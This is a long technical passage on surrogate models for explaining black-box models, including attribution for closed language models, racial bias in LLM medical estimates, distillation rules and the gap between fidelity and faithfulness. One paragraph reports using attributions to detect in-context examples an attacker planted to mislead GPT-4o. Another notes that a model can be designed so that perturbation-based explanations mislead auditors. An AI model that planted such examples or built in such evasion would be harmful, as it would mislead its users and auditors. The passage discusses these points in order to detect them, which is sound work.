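The last few per cent of variation may matter a lot to an investigator. A flaw that affects 6% of patients contributes little to the total variation, so a short surrogate can omit it and still have a high R². A longer surrogate may include the flaw, but a reader may overlook it among 128 terms. In the audits, the separate list of problems was more useful than the formula for finding flaws, although the list needed checking.

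One response is to require perfect fidelity and see how large the surrogate becomes. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. The term "born-again" comes from Breiman and Shang, whose trees only approximated the ensemble.

Their method needs white-box access. Every tree in the forest splits features at certain thresholds, and together these thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes within which the forest's output is constant. The new tree therefore needs no other thresholds. To find the shallowest tree for a region R made of such boxes, the algorithm uses the recursion

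depth(R) = 0 if all boxes in R have the same output, and otherwise the minimum over splits of 1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part)).

The algorithm stores the answer for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. With ten small trees and up to 17 features, the algorithm finished within a minute on average.

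A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest can be much larger than the forest. Suppose nine trees each test a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority decides. The forest has 18 leaves. A single tree that tests one feature at a time needs 252, because it must continue until one side has five votes. Trepan could represent the same model with one test, "at least five of nine". How readable a surrogate can be therefore depends on the tests it may use as well as on the target.

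Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. Their results show the same growth, with large differences between data sets. The last column gives the size after *pruning*, which removes any split that has no training examples on one side.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
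| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| Average of six data sets | 51 | 567 | 33 |

These are the trees with the least depth. Trees built to have the fewest leaves instead average 227 leaves, still more than four times the size of the forest.

Most of an exact tree covers inputs that never occur in the data, and some that cannot occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes these parts and hardly changes accuracy on new data (0.803 against 0.804 on average). But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input, so the two may disagree about an unusual applicant. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs. In 2026 two research groups applied this idea to the related task of removing trees from a forest without changing its decisions.

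An outsider who can only query a model cannot, in general, build a born-again tree from it. The tree surrogate of the spam filter was exact only because the investigator could query every mask. With numerical features, a threshold can lie anywhere between two queried values, so no finite number of queries can prove that the surrogate matches the target everywhere.

### A few local surrogates in place of one global model

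A target may be simple in each part of its input space but complicated as a whole. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) use this in *EXPLAINREDUCE* by fitting hundreds of local surrogates and keeping only a few. They observed that the local surrogate for one input often predicts the target's outputs on many other inputs just as well, so most of a large collection is redundant.

Their procedure computes the error ℓ of every local surrogate g_i on every input x_j, then looks for a set S of k surrogates that minimises

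(1/n) · Σ_j min_{i in S} ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)).

The error for each input is therefore the lowest error among the chosen surrogates. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one surrogate at a time, always the one that reduces the average error most. Suppose three local surrogates of a credit model have the following errors on four applicants.

| Surrogate | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
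|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The algorithm picks B first because B has the lowest average error, then adds A, which brings the average down to about 0.07. A and C together would have reached 0.02. A general theorem guarantees that this kind of search achieves at least 63% of the error reduction of the best set of the same size. In the experiments of Seppäläinen and colleagues, it usually came close to the best set.

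They tested the method on 12 data sets with several ways of making local surrogates, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad. On many of the data sets, five surrogates predicted the target's outputs on new inputs about as well as the full collection of 500, and sometimes better. Four logistic regressions summarised a random forest that separates two kinds of particle jet in collider data, and their coefficients agreed with physical theory. For instance, greater width made a jet more likely to be classified as a gluon jet.

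A collection of local surrogates is not always better than one global model. On the Adult census data, a single linear model had a lower average error on new inputs than the local surrogates combined, but its error was within the chosen tolerance for only about 60% of people, fewer than the local surrogates covered.

The summary also lacks a description of where each surrogate applies, which a reader needs. The algorithm chooses surrogates by their errors and doesn't produce such a description. For a new input, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar training input and use its surrogate, so the explanation consists of five short formulas and a data set to search. In a decision tree, the tests define where each leaf applies, so a rejected applicant can follow them to the leaf that decided her case.

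## Attribution for closed language models

The target models so far mostly returned a score or a label, which a surrogate can predict directly, but a commercial chatbot returns text. An answer of several sentences has no single score to explain, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Many providers also withhold the probabilities that would reveal small changes in the output, and they charge for every query.

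### Turning text into a number

A prompt that allows only a few answers avoids the first problem. Liu and colleagues, who use cheap proxy models to explain expensive ones, asked GPT-4o to label sentences as "positive" or "negative". They read the log-probabilities of those two words from the API and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. For multiple-choice questions, they did the same with the letters A to D.

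Free text needs a *scoring function*, which turns each answer into a number. Liu and colleagues score an answer by its similarity to the original one. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

f(z) = cos( e(answer to the masked prompt), e(original answer) ).

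The original answer scores 1, and answers with a different meaning score lower. Explaining a written answer then becomes a regression problem, so an investigator can fit LIME or Kernel SHAP to the scores.

Suppose a chatbot receives the question "Which river flows through Vienna, the capital of Austria?" and the investigator masks two parts of it.

| Parts kept | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both | The Danube | 1.0 |
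| "Vienna" only | The Danube | 1.0 |
| "the capital of Austria" only | The Danube | 1.0 |
| neither | The Nile | 0.3 |

Suppose two parts of a prompt contain the same information, and including either or both raises the model's output by 0.7. A method that deletes one part at a time gives both a score of zero, because deleting either alone changes nothing. The Shapley value of each is 0.35, because each contributes 0.7 when added first and nothing when added second. Prompts often repeat information like this, so the masks need to remove several parts at once.

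A long answer makes several claims, and different parts of the prompt may account for each. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, therefore explain one chosen sentence of the answer at a time, and they divide the prompt into sentences instead of words. They use three ways to score how much of the chosen sentence survives when the prompt changes:

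- *Similarity* is the highest cosine between the chosen sentence and any sentence of the new answer.
- *Entailment* uses a separate language model to judge whether the new answer implies the chosen sentence or contradicts it.
- *Likelihood* is the probability that the target assigns to the exact words of the chosen sentence after the changed prompt. A text-only API does not return it.

The choice of score matters because each one misses some changes in the answer. Adding the word "not" may barely lower the similarity score. The entailment score compares only two of the judge's options and leaves out the third, "neutral", so a new answer that omits the fact altogether can still score well.

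### Random answers

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable token each time, which reduces variation between runs but does not always remove it. An investigator could ask each question several times and average the scores, but this usually wastes queries when the goal is to fit a surrogate.

Suppose the budget is B queries, and the investigator sends each mask r times, which allows B/r different masks. The answers to one mask vary with variance σ², and the linear surrogate misses the target's average score by an error with variance τ². The variance of the fitted weights is then proportional to

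(τ² + σ²/r) / (B/r) = (r·τ² + σ²) / B,

which is smallest at r = 1. New masks average out both kinds of error, while repeated masks average out only the randomness of the answers.

The same reasoning helps when a provider withholds probabilities. The investigator can sample answers at a temperature of 1 and code each "positive" as 1 and each "negative" as 0. The average over many samples would approach the probability, so the regression can use one coded answer per mask instead of an estimated probability.

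### The price of an explanation

When Liu and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, querying it with 1,000 masked versions of a 500-token prompt, with 20-token answers, cost at most $1.45. For a 10,000-token document, the maximum is about $25. Longer prompts also tend to need more queries, because they have more parts to distinguish, and each query costs more. The researchers spent around $20,000 on queries to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

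ProxySPEX reduces the number of queries per explanation, and amortised explainers reuse the same training across many inputs. Liu and colleagues instead send most of the queries to a cheaper model. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose candidate proxies small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, such as Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B.
2. Take an input on which the proxy and the target give the same answer. Fit one surrogate to the proxy and another to the target, each with 1,000 masked versions of the input. Then measure how often each surrogate predicts the *target's* answer on masked inputs. These shares are q_proxy and q_direct.
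3. Compute d = q_proxy − 0.9·q_direct, repeat step 2 on further inputs, and calculate a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. Accept the proxy if the whole interval lies above zero and reject it if the whole interval lies below. If there is no decision after 50 inputs, reject it.
4. For each new input, ask both models for their answers. If they agree, run LIME or Kernel SHAP on the proxy and use the result to explain the target.
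5. If they disagree, run LIME or Kernel SHAP on the target at full price.

Suppose the direct surrogate is right 90% of the time and the proxy's surrogate 85%, so d averages 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 10 inputs, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.09, so the test continues. After 20, it is 0.008 to 0.072, and the proxy passes.

Checking the interval after every input raises the risk of a wrong acceptance above the nominal 1%, but on average 98.9% of acceptances in the experiments were correct. The test was stricter than necessary with LIME, rejecting between a fifth and a quarter of the proxies that were good enough. This matters little if another proxy passes, because the investigator can store the target's answers and reuse them to test any number of proxies.

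The experiments covered 12 models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions. Proxies kept over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations and cut costs by 88.2% overall. With LIME and the best locally run proxy, the cost of explaining GPT-4o fell by a factor of 14.2 for sentiment analysis but only 5.6 for multiple-choice questions, where testing the proxy and explaining disagreements directly still took 18% of the original cost.

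A proxy on the investigator's own computer has another advantage, since it returns every probability even if the target returns only text.

### The same answer for different reasons

The check in step 4 compares one answer from each model. Two models may both classify a review as positive, one because of the word "superb" and the other because of "family". An explanation describes how the answer would change if words were missing, and a single matching answer provides almost no information about that.

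The test on the whole task provides better evidence because it compares predictions with the target's answers on masked inputs. But it concerns the average input, so a proxy can pass and still explain a particular input badly. It also compares labels, which different attributions can predict equally well. Consider two surrogates for a review with two words, where a score above 0.5 means "positive":

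- g1 = 0.2 + 0.6·z1 + 0.1·z2
- g2 = 0.1 + 0.5·z1 + 0.3·z2

They give the same label for all four masks, so each would have perfect fidelity to the other by this measure, even though the second word counts three times as much in g2.

An explanation with almost no content can still produce high agreement on labels. In the sentiment results for LIME, before any check for agreement, surrogates fitted to the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, predicted that model's answers 98.8% of the time, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same answer whatever words were missing. The same surrogates predicted GPT-4o mini's answers only 12.7% of the time. Because there are two possible labels, reversing every prediction would raise this to 87.3%, slightly above the 86.9% for surrogates fitted to the much more capable Qwen 2.5 7B.

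For the larger Qwen 2.5 72B, a direct explanation was right 90.5% of the time, so a proxy must reach 81.5% to pass. Reversing the smallest model's predictions gives 71.9%. A proxy could therefore lose about half of the direct explanation's advantage over this crude baseline and still pass. Comparing each proxy with a surrogate that always predicts the most common answer would make the test more informative.

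Liu and colleagues also ran two tests that depend on the target's own performance. In the first, GPT-4o answered questions after seeing a list of worked examples, and the researchers used Kernel SHAP to remove the least important examples while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 46% of the examples at random, 55% with a proxy's explanations and 60% with explanations of GPT-4o itself. The proxies reached 91.7% of the result from explaining GPT-4o directly, but random deletion reached 76%. The proxies' improvement over random deletion was about two-thirds as large as that from direct explanations.

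In the second test, the researchers used the attributions to find examples that an attacker had planted to mislead GPT-4o. Removing the flagged examples raised its sentiment accuracy to 94.0% with a proxy and 94.2% with direct explanations, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random. Planted examples may be easier to recognise because they mislead many models in similar ways. Liu and colleagues warn that small proxies may match large models less well on difficult reasoning tasks.

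### A surrogate trained on prompts and responses

Rezaee and colleagues train their surrogate on the target's responses, and their finished explainer needs no further queries to the target. The surrogate is an *energy-based model*, a network E(x, y) whose output, called the energy, should be low when a response y fits a prompt x and high when it does not. It only has to score a given response, which is much easier than predicting what the target would write.

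1. Collect 20,000 prompts with the target's responses, split them into sentences, and convert each sentence into an embedding.
2. Create wrong pairs. Some combine a prompt with a response that a person or another language model wrote. Others combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt.
3. Train E to tell the genuine pair from the wrong ones by minimising

   −log[ h(x, y) / ( h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′) ) ], with h = exp(−E/0.1),

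   where the sum runs over the wrong pairs.
4. Train a second network, the explainer, which receives the prompt and the chosen sentence y_T and gives every prompt sentence a value m_i between 0 and 1. It minimises

   E(x ⊙ m, y_T) − E(x ⊙ (1 − m), y_T) + 0.005·Σ m_i.

5. From time to time, query the target with only the sentences that the explainer selects, and train E further on the new responses.

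The loss in step 3 is small when the genuine pair has a much lower energy than the others. With energies of 0.1 for the genuine pair and 0.3 and 0.4 for two wrong pairs, the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. In step 4, the first term rewards selecting sentences that fit y_T, the second penalises leaving out sentences that fit it, and the third keeps the selection short. The surrogate supplies the gradients for this training, as the student does in DAX.

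Wrong pairs containing responses from other writers train E to recognise the target's style, while those made of mismatched fragments train it to recognise which sentences belong together. Rezaee and colleagues tested this on 500 response sentences, each with one prompt sentence that led to it and another that only shared its topic. When trained only on style, E identified the prompt sentence that led to the response 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. It reached 84% with mismatched fragments alone and 95% with both.

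However, this result does not show that E has learned what the *target* depends on. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test cases, and almost any competent model's answer to a question about fuel will mention fuel. Steps 1 to 4 also never show what the target writes when a sentence is missing, which LIME measures directly. Only step 5 shows this, and Rezaee and colleagues found that step optional on their benchmarks. They describe their attributions as observational rather than causal.

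### Plausible and faithful selections

Rezaee and colleagues measured plausibility by comparing the explainer's selections with those of other methods. For GPT-4o mini's answers to everyday questions, the explainer's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top selections in 75% of cases and among GPT-4o mini's own in 64%.

One disagreement shows the limits of this measure. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". For a sentence in the reply that used a box of cookies as its example, the explainer gave the instruction 0.82 of the weight, while Gemini gave it 0.20 and GPT-4o mini gave it none. Deleting the instruction and querying the target again can settle which weight is right, but collecting weights from more models cannot.

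The faithfulness test has the target model write one new answer from the selected sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences. The *faithfulness gap* is the first answer's score minus the second's, so a good selection has a large positive gap. The targets were two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts.

| Method | Entailment, Llama | Entailment, Gemma | Similarity, Llama | Similarity, Gemma |
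|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based explainer | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Asking the target itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

LIME was more faithful than the energy-based explainer in every comparison, with a narrow lead on entailment and a wide one on similarity. It also scored higher on likelihood, with 0.421 against 0.124 on Llama. Matching words between the facts and the biography scored higher still, at 0.725, although this method ignores how the model works. Rezaee and colleagues give most weight to entailment because the other scores reward literal copying. But biographies written from a list of facts involve a lot of copying, so word overlap may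 often identify the right fact.

The researchers also compared the explainer with methods that use the targets' internals or probabilities, scoring all of them by entailment. Access to the target's internals did not guarantee a more faithful explanation. On Gemma, the explainer's gap of 0.228 was well above those of GradientSHAP, which averages gradients (0.160), and attention rollout, which traces how much each layer draws on each word (0.084). Access to probabilities did help on Llama, where the explainer's gap of 0.108 was below those of LIME with likelihoods (0.149) and of deleting one sentence at a time and measuring the fall in likelihood (0.123).

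The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. A random half of the prompt would score zero on average, because the selected and remaining halves are interchangeable. A single random sentence would score far below zero, because the rest of the prompt contains most of the facts. The negative scores for random sentences may therefore partly reflect small selections. A fair comparison would have every method select the same number of sentences.

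The explainer's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so it reaches the explainer's 20,000 training queries after 20 prompts. This comparison favors the explainer, since the prompts averaged about 15 sentences and a linear model with 16 unknowns may need far fewer than 1,000 queries. At 200 queries per prompt, LIME would reach 20,000 after 100 prompts. Training the explainer also took about 30 hours on two graphics cards, and an investigator has to repeat it for each target and kind of task.

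### How language models weigh medical risks

A global surrogate can show how a language model treats a whole class of cases. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could fit a linear regression to them without a scoring function.

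In a second experiment, they asked for estimates of kidney function from age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Doctors once used an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%, but medical societies have since rejected the adjustment. The surrogate had the same form as that equation, including a separate factor for race.

| Effect on the model's estimate | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
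|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (percentage points of risk) | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease (points) | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Current smoking (points) | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Ten more years of age (points) | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Black instead of white (kidney function) | +15.3% | +22.7% | +0.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet thus made a larger racial adjustment than the rejected equation. If it estimated a white patient's kidney function at 55, it would typically estimate about 67 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Such overestimates can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

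This evidence about race is stronger than the evidence from the COMPAS comparison, because Tan and colleagues could not rule out that COMPAS used facts missing from their data. Han and colleagues wrote the whole prompt and assigned race independently of the other features, so no unrecorded difference between patients can explain the effect. However, the finding applies only to their prompts and to these versions of the models, which are now several generations old.

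The smaller coefficients are less certain. The surrogate of Gemini 1.5 Pro gave uric acid a slightly negative weight, −0.046 with a 95% interval from −0.071 to −0.021, although high uric acid is associated with heart disease. Han and colleagues asked the model about each patient ten times at a temperature of zero, and ten near-identical answers contain little more information than one. An ordinary regression treats all 200,000 answers as independent, which can make its intervals too narrow by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. If the uric acid interval were 3.2 times as wide, it would include zero. The kidney experiment used one answer per patient, so it does not have this problem.

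The linear formulas for cardiovascular risk accounted for 68% to 88% of the variation in the models' answers. Han and colleagues also checked the formulas against the health records of 357,113 people in Britain, where the GPT-4 surrogate ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard medical calculator (a concordance of 0.736 against 0.726). They present this as evidence that the surrogate is a relevant approximation, but the comparison measures how accurately the surrogate ranks people's risk, not how closely it matches GPT-4's answers.

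The same distinction applies to another reported advantage of the surrogates. Their predictions varied smoothly, while the language models' answers clustered around particular values. Smoothness may help a doctor who wants a risk estimate, but an auditor who relies on the surrogate will miss the clustering.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Alternatively, an investigator can use one query instead of 1,000 by asking the target which parts of the prompt mattered. Rezaee and colleagues object that the explanation comes from the same process the investigator wants to check. Han and colleagues add that small changes in wording can alter such explanations considerably, whereas a fitted formula always gives the same explanation for the same patient.

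The faithfulness results are mixed. Measured by entailment, Gemma's explanations of its own answers had the largest gap of any black-box method (0.289), ahead of LIME, while Llama's had a gap of only 0.066, smaller than the energy-based explainer's. Measured by similarity, both models' explanations had negative gaps, meaning the sentences they left out preserved more of the answer than the ones they selected.

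If a model had special insight into its own answers, it should explain them better than other models can. Gemma explained its own answers more faithfully than Gemini (0.240) or Llama (0.143) did, but this advantage disappeared under similarity scoring. Llama explained its own answers less faithfully than Gemini (0.120) and Gemma (0.083) did, so its self-explanations show no sign of such insight.

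Asking a model directly can also miss a bias that a surrogate would reveal. The model's answer might correctly state that doctors no longer adjust kidney function estimates for race, even though the model still produces higher estimates for Black patients. An investigator can detect this bias by changing only the patient's race in the prompt and comparing the estimates.

### Limits on training a surrogate

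Whether an auditor may train a surrogate on a closed model's outputs depends mainly on the provider's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but accuses three Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would let the government identify foreign companies and people who carry out "model extraction attacks". As introduced, its definition includes extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to train another AI model, where the terms specifically forbid this. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries. The definition has no exemption for audits, though it excludes training that the terms or the owner allow. The Lobby's tracker page, *Deterring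 American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), reports that a committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. An auditor whose provider forbids such training therefore needs permission, and a foreign auditor would have more reason to get it if the bill passed. Permission would also reduce the risk that the provider deliberately alters the answers it gives the auditor. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected malicious distillers. Thousands of similar queries from an auditor could trigger this defence, and the surrogate would then reflect the altered answers instead of the ones ordinary users receive.

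## When a surrogate's explanation is true of the target model

Every method that uses a surrogate infers that the target f relies on feature A because the surrogate g matches f and relies on A. Fidelity measures that match by comparing the outputs of g and f. But the conclusion is a claim about *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation names what the target's output depends on. The inference can fail even when g matches f and relies on A, because two functions can give the same outputs on the inputs compared while relying on different features.

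Much of the literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for one idea. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) notes that fidelity is "also referred to as faithfulness or truthfulness". *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement with the black box's predictions, then calls the error that LIME minimises "unfaithfulness". When a paper reports a "faithful" explanation, the reader has to check whether the researchers compared the surrogate's outputs with the target's or tested the features the explanation names.

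### Correlated features

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who has missed a payment (x1 = 1) and ignores everything else. The lender usually sends a reminder letter after a missed payment, so x1 equals x2 in 98% of records, where x2 = 1 means the person has received a letter. An investigator fits a surrogate that refuses everyone who has received a letter.

| Missed payment (x1) | Letter (x2) | Target f | Surrogate g | Share of records | Share of uniform queries |
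|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | accept | accept | 49% | 25% |
| no | yes | accept | refuse | 1% | 25% |
| yes | no | refuse | accept | 1% | 25% |
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse | 49% | 25% |

The surrogate has 98% fidelity on the lender's records, but it uses the wrong feature. If the investigator instead draws x1 and x2 independently and uniformly, fidelity falls to 50%, which reveals the error.

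The records also contain some evidence of the mistake, because the surrogate is wrong about every person for whom the two features differ. There are about 20 such people in 1,000 records, which is enough to reveal the mistake, but an average over all the records hides them. If the features always agreed, we could tell the two models apart only by testing them on invented applicants.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that ProPublica mistook a property of its surrogate for a property of COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after controlling for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and might not use race at all. If a linear model fits the effect of age badly, its race term can compensate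 for part of the error, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

Fidelity also does little to help choose between rival explanations. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult census data. For each person, he fitted one linear surrogate to a sample of similar real people and another to the same sample after shuffling each feature separately, which breaks the correlations between features. The two surrogates ranked different features first for 20.4% of the people, although their mean squared errors on real records were nearly the same (0.0064 and 0.0066). Some of these differences come from sampling noise, since drawing a new sample changed the top feature for 8.0% of the people.

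*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across those models is false of at least one. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this conflict. The investigator of the lender could likewise report that the target relies on missed payments, reminder letters or both, and then run further queries to find out which.

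### Queries that never occur

Those queries may combine features in ways that never occur in real data, though an applicant with a letter but no missed payment is merely unusual. Burger tested this on breast cancer data, in which the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.998. When he varied the two independently with random noise, 66.4% of the samples lay farther from real records than 90% of real records do. When the noise preserved the correlation, 11.7% did.

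Some queries describe people who could not exist. With five numerical features from the Adult data, 72.9% of the independent samples broke physical constraints, mostly because they contained a negative capital gain or capital loss. If a person has zero for both, normally distributed noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of the samples. Samples that preserved the correlations between features broke the constraints about as often (73.2%). Resampling real records produced no impossible values, but it also preserves the correlations that hide a wrong attribution.

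Training doesn't ensure that a model behaves sensibly on inputs unlike those it has seen. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn that its outputs on such inputs may have no meaningful relation to the features. A surrogate fitted to these outputs may describe behaviour that no real applicant will encounter. A developer can also design a deployed model to make explanations based on perturbed inputs misleading.

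The right queries therefore depend on the question. Real records are enough to predict how the lender will treat its usual applicants. To find out whether the model uses x1 or x2, the investigator has to vary one without the other, which can be done by changing only the letter in real applicants' records. The resulting inputs are rare in the lender's data but plausible.

### Close outputs, different slopes

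Consider a surrogate that differs from its target by a very fast, very small ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + 0.01·sin(10,000x).

The outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.01, so the surrogate g would pass almost any test of fidelity. But the slope of g is the slope of f plus 100·cos(10,000x). If f has a slope of 1, the slope of g varies between −99 and 101 and has the wrong sign almost half the time. An attribution read from the gradient of g would be useless for explaining f.

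If the surrogate g is within 0.01 of the target f both before and after a change in x, the change's effect on g differs from its effect on f by at most 0.02, however large the change. The same limit applies to Shapley values, because each one is a weighted average of changes in output. For Shapley values, a low average error is not enough, because g must be within 0.01 of f on every mask, including those that produce implausible inputs.

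Showing that the surrogate's gradient is close to the target's requires a further assumption about smoothness. If the slope of f − g changes by at most K per unit of x, then away from the ends of the range the slopes of f and g differ by at most √(0.02·K). This limit is 0.14 when K = 1, but 141 for the ripple, where K = 1,000,000. An investigator can choose a smooth surrogate but cannot confirm from a finite number of queries that the target is smooth. Attackers who use a surrogate's gradient face the same problem, since they need it to align with the target's.

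### Tests of an explanation

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. The ones that matter most for surrogates are these:

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fidelity | Compare g with f on inputs that were not used to fit g | g predicts f on inputs of that kind |
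| Deletion | Remove features from the input, highest attribution first, and query f after each step | The output of f responds to the removal of those features |
| Insertion | Start from a blank input, restore features in the same order, and query f | Those features are enough to bring back the output |
| Planted ground truth | Explain a target whose workings the tester knows | The method can recover that kind of reason from that kind of target |

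### Held-out fidelity

A fidelity score depends heavily on where the tester measures it. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points in a plane, then fitted a logistic surrogate around each of 50 points near the class boundary. On new samples, the surrogates' mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, so they hardly affected the average.

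He also proposes a score that compares the surrogate with a simple reference r, such as a model that always gives the target's average output:

skill = 1 − (error of g) / (error of r).

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than the reference scores 0. The average score was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 close to the explained point, where the surrogate's error was only about a quarter lower than the reference's. Points near a decision boundary are a hard case, so surrogates may do better elsewhere.

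Shrestha and colleagues report that their nonlinear method lowered the error by an average of 64.8% compared with LIME. They measured only the match between outputs, so their result does not show that the attributions became more accurate.

A neural student doesn't always fit its target closely, even though it can have the same architecture. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that on handwritten digits, a small student chose the same class as its teacher for over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the best student of a five-network ensemble agreed with the ensemble on only 86%.

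Training failed to produce a perfect copy even when the teacher and student had identical architectures, which made one possible, so lack of capacity was not the main cause of the mismatch. One such student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the blend, but 25% was not enough. An outsider with only black-box access can't use this method because they don't have the teacher's weights.

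As a control, the researchers also trained students on a different, independently trained teacher and measured how well those students matched the original teacher. They often matched it nearly as well as its own students did. Accurate models agree largely because they are right on most of the same inputs. Two models that each classify 95% of images correctly, for example, must agree on at least 90% of them. High agreement between a surrogate and its target may therefore reveal little that is specific to that target. An auditor could run a similar control by fitting a second surrogate to another model for the same task, then checking that the first surrogate matches the target clearly better than the second does.

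Language models show a similar gap. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation improved students whose reasoning did not closely match their teachers'. On two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to do worse.

A surrogate can also match its target well and still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

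| Model | Variation in actual costs explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The 8% that the surrogate missed included what made the network better than a linear model. This is a fault when a reader uses the surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs, but not when they use it to explain the network, because a good surrogate should copy the network's mistakes. Eshbaugh's experiment concerns the gap between a model and the data and does not test whether the surrogate relied on the same features as the network.

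### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests query the target itself, so they can catch errors that held-out fidelity misses. If the investigator removes the reminder letter from an application and the lender's decision stays the same, that is evidence against a surrogate's explanation that the decision depended on the letter.

Kumar and Ahuja identify two faults in deletion tests. The altered inputs may be unrealistic, and nobody knows how to delete a feature cleanly, because whatever replaces it is itself a value. In the lender's model, setting x1 to zero means that the applicant has missed no payments, not that her payment history is unknown. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, this "deletion" changes nothing, although x1 alone decided her acceptance.

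They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and avoid them altogether. That is reasonable when comparing methods separated by small margins, such as DAX's lead over RISE, but too strict when checking a single finding. If changing one feature of a plausible input changes the output of f, then f depends on that feature, whatever any surrogate suggests. If the output doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that f ignores the feature, because another feature may carry the same information.

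They also propose checking the tests themselves by replacing more and more of an explanation with random content, which should make its score worse. Earlier tests of concept-based explanations, which describe an image classifier in terms of concepts such as wheels or windows, failed this check.

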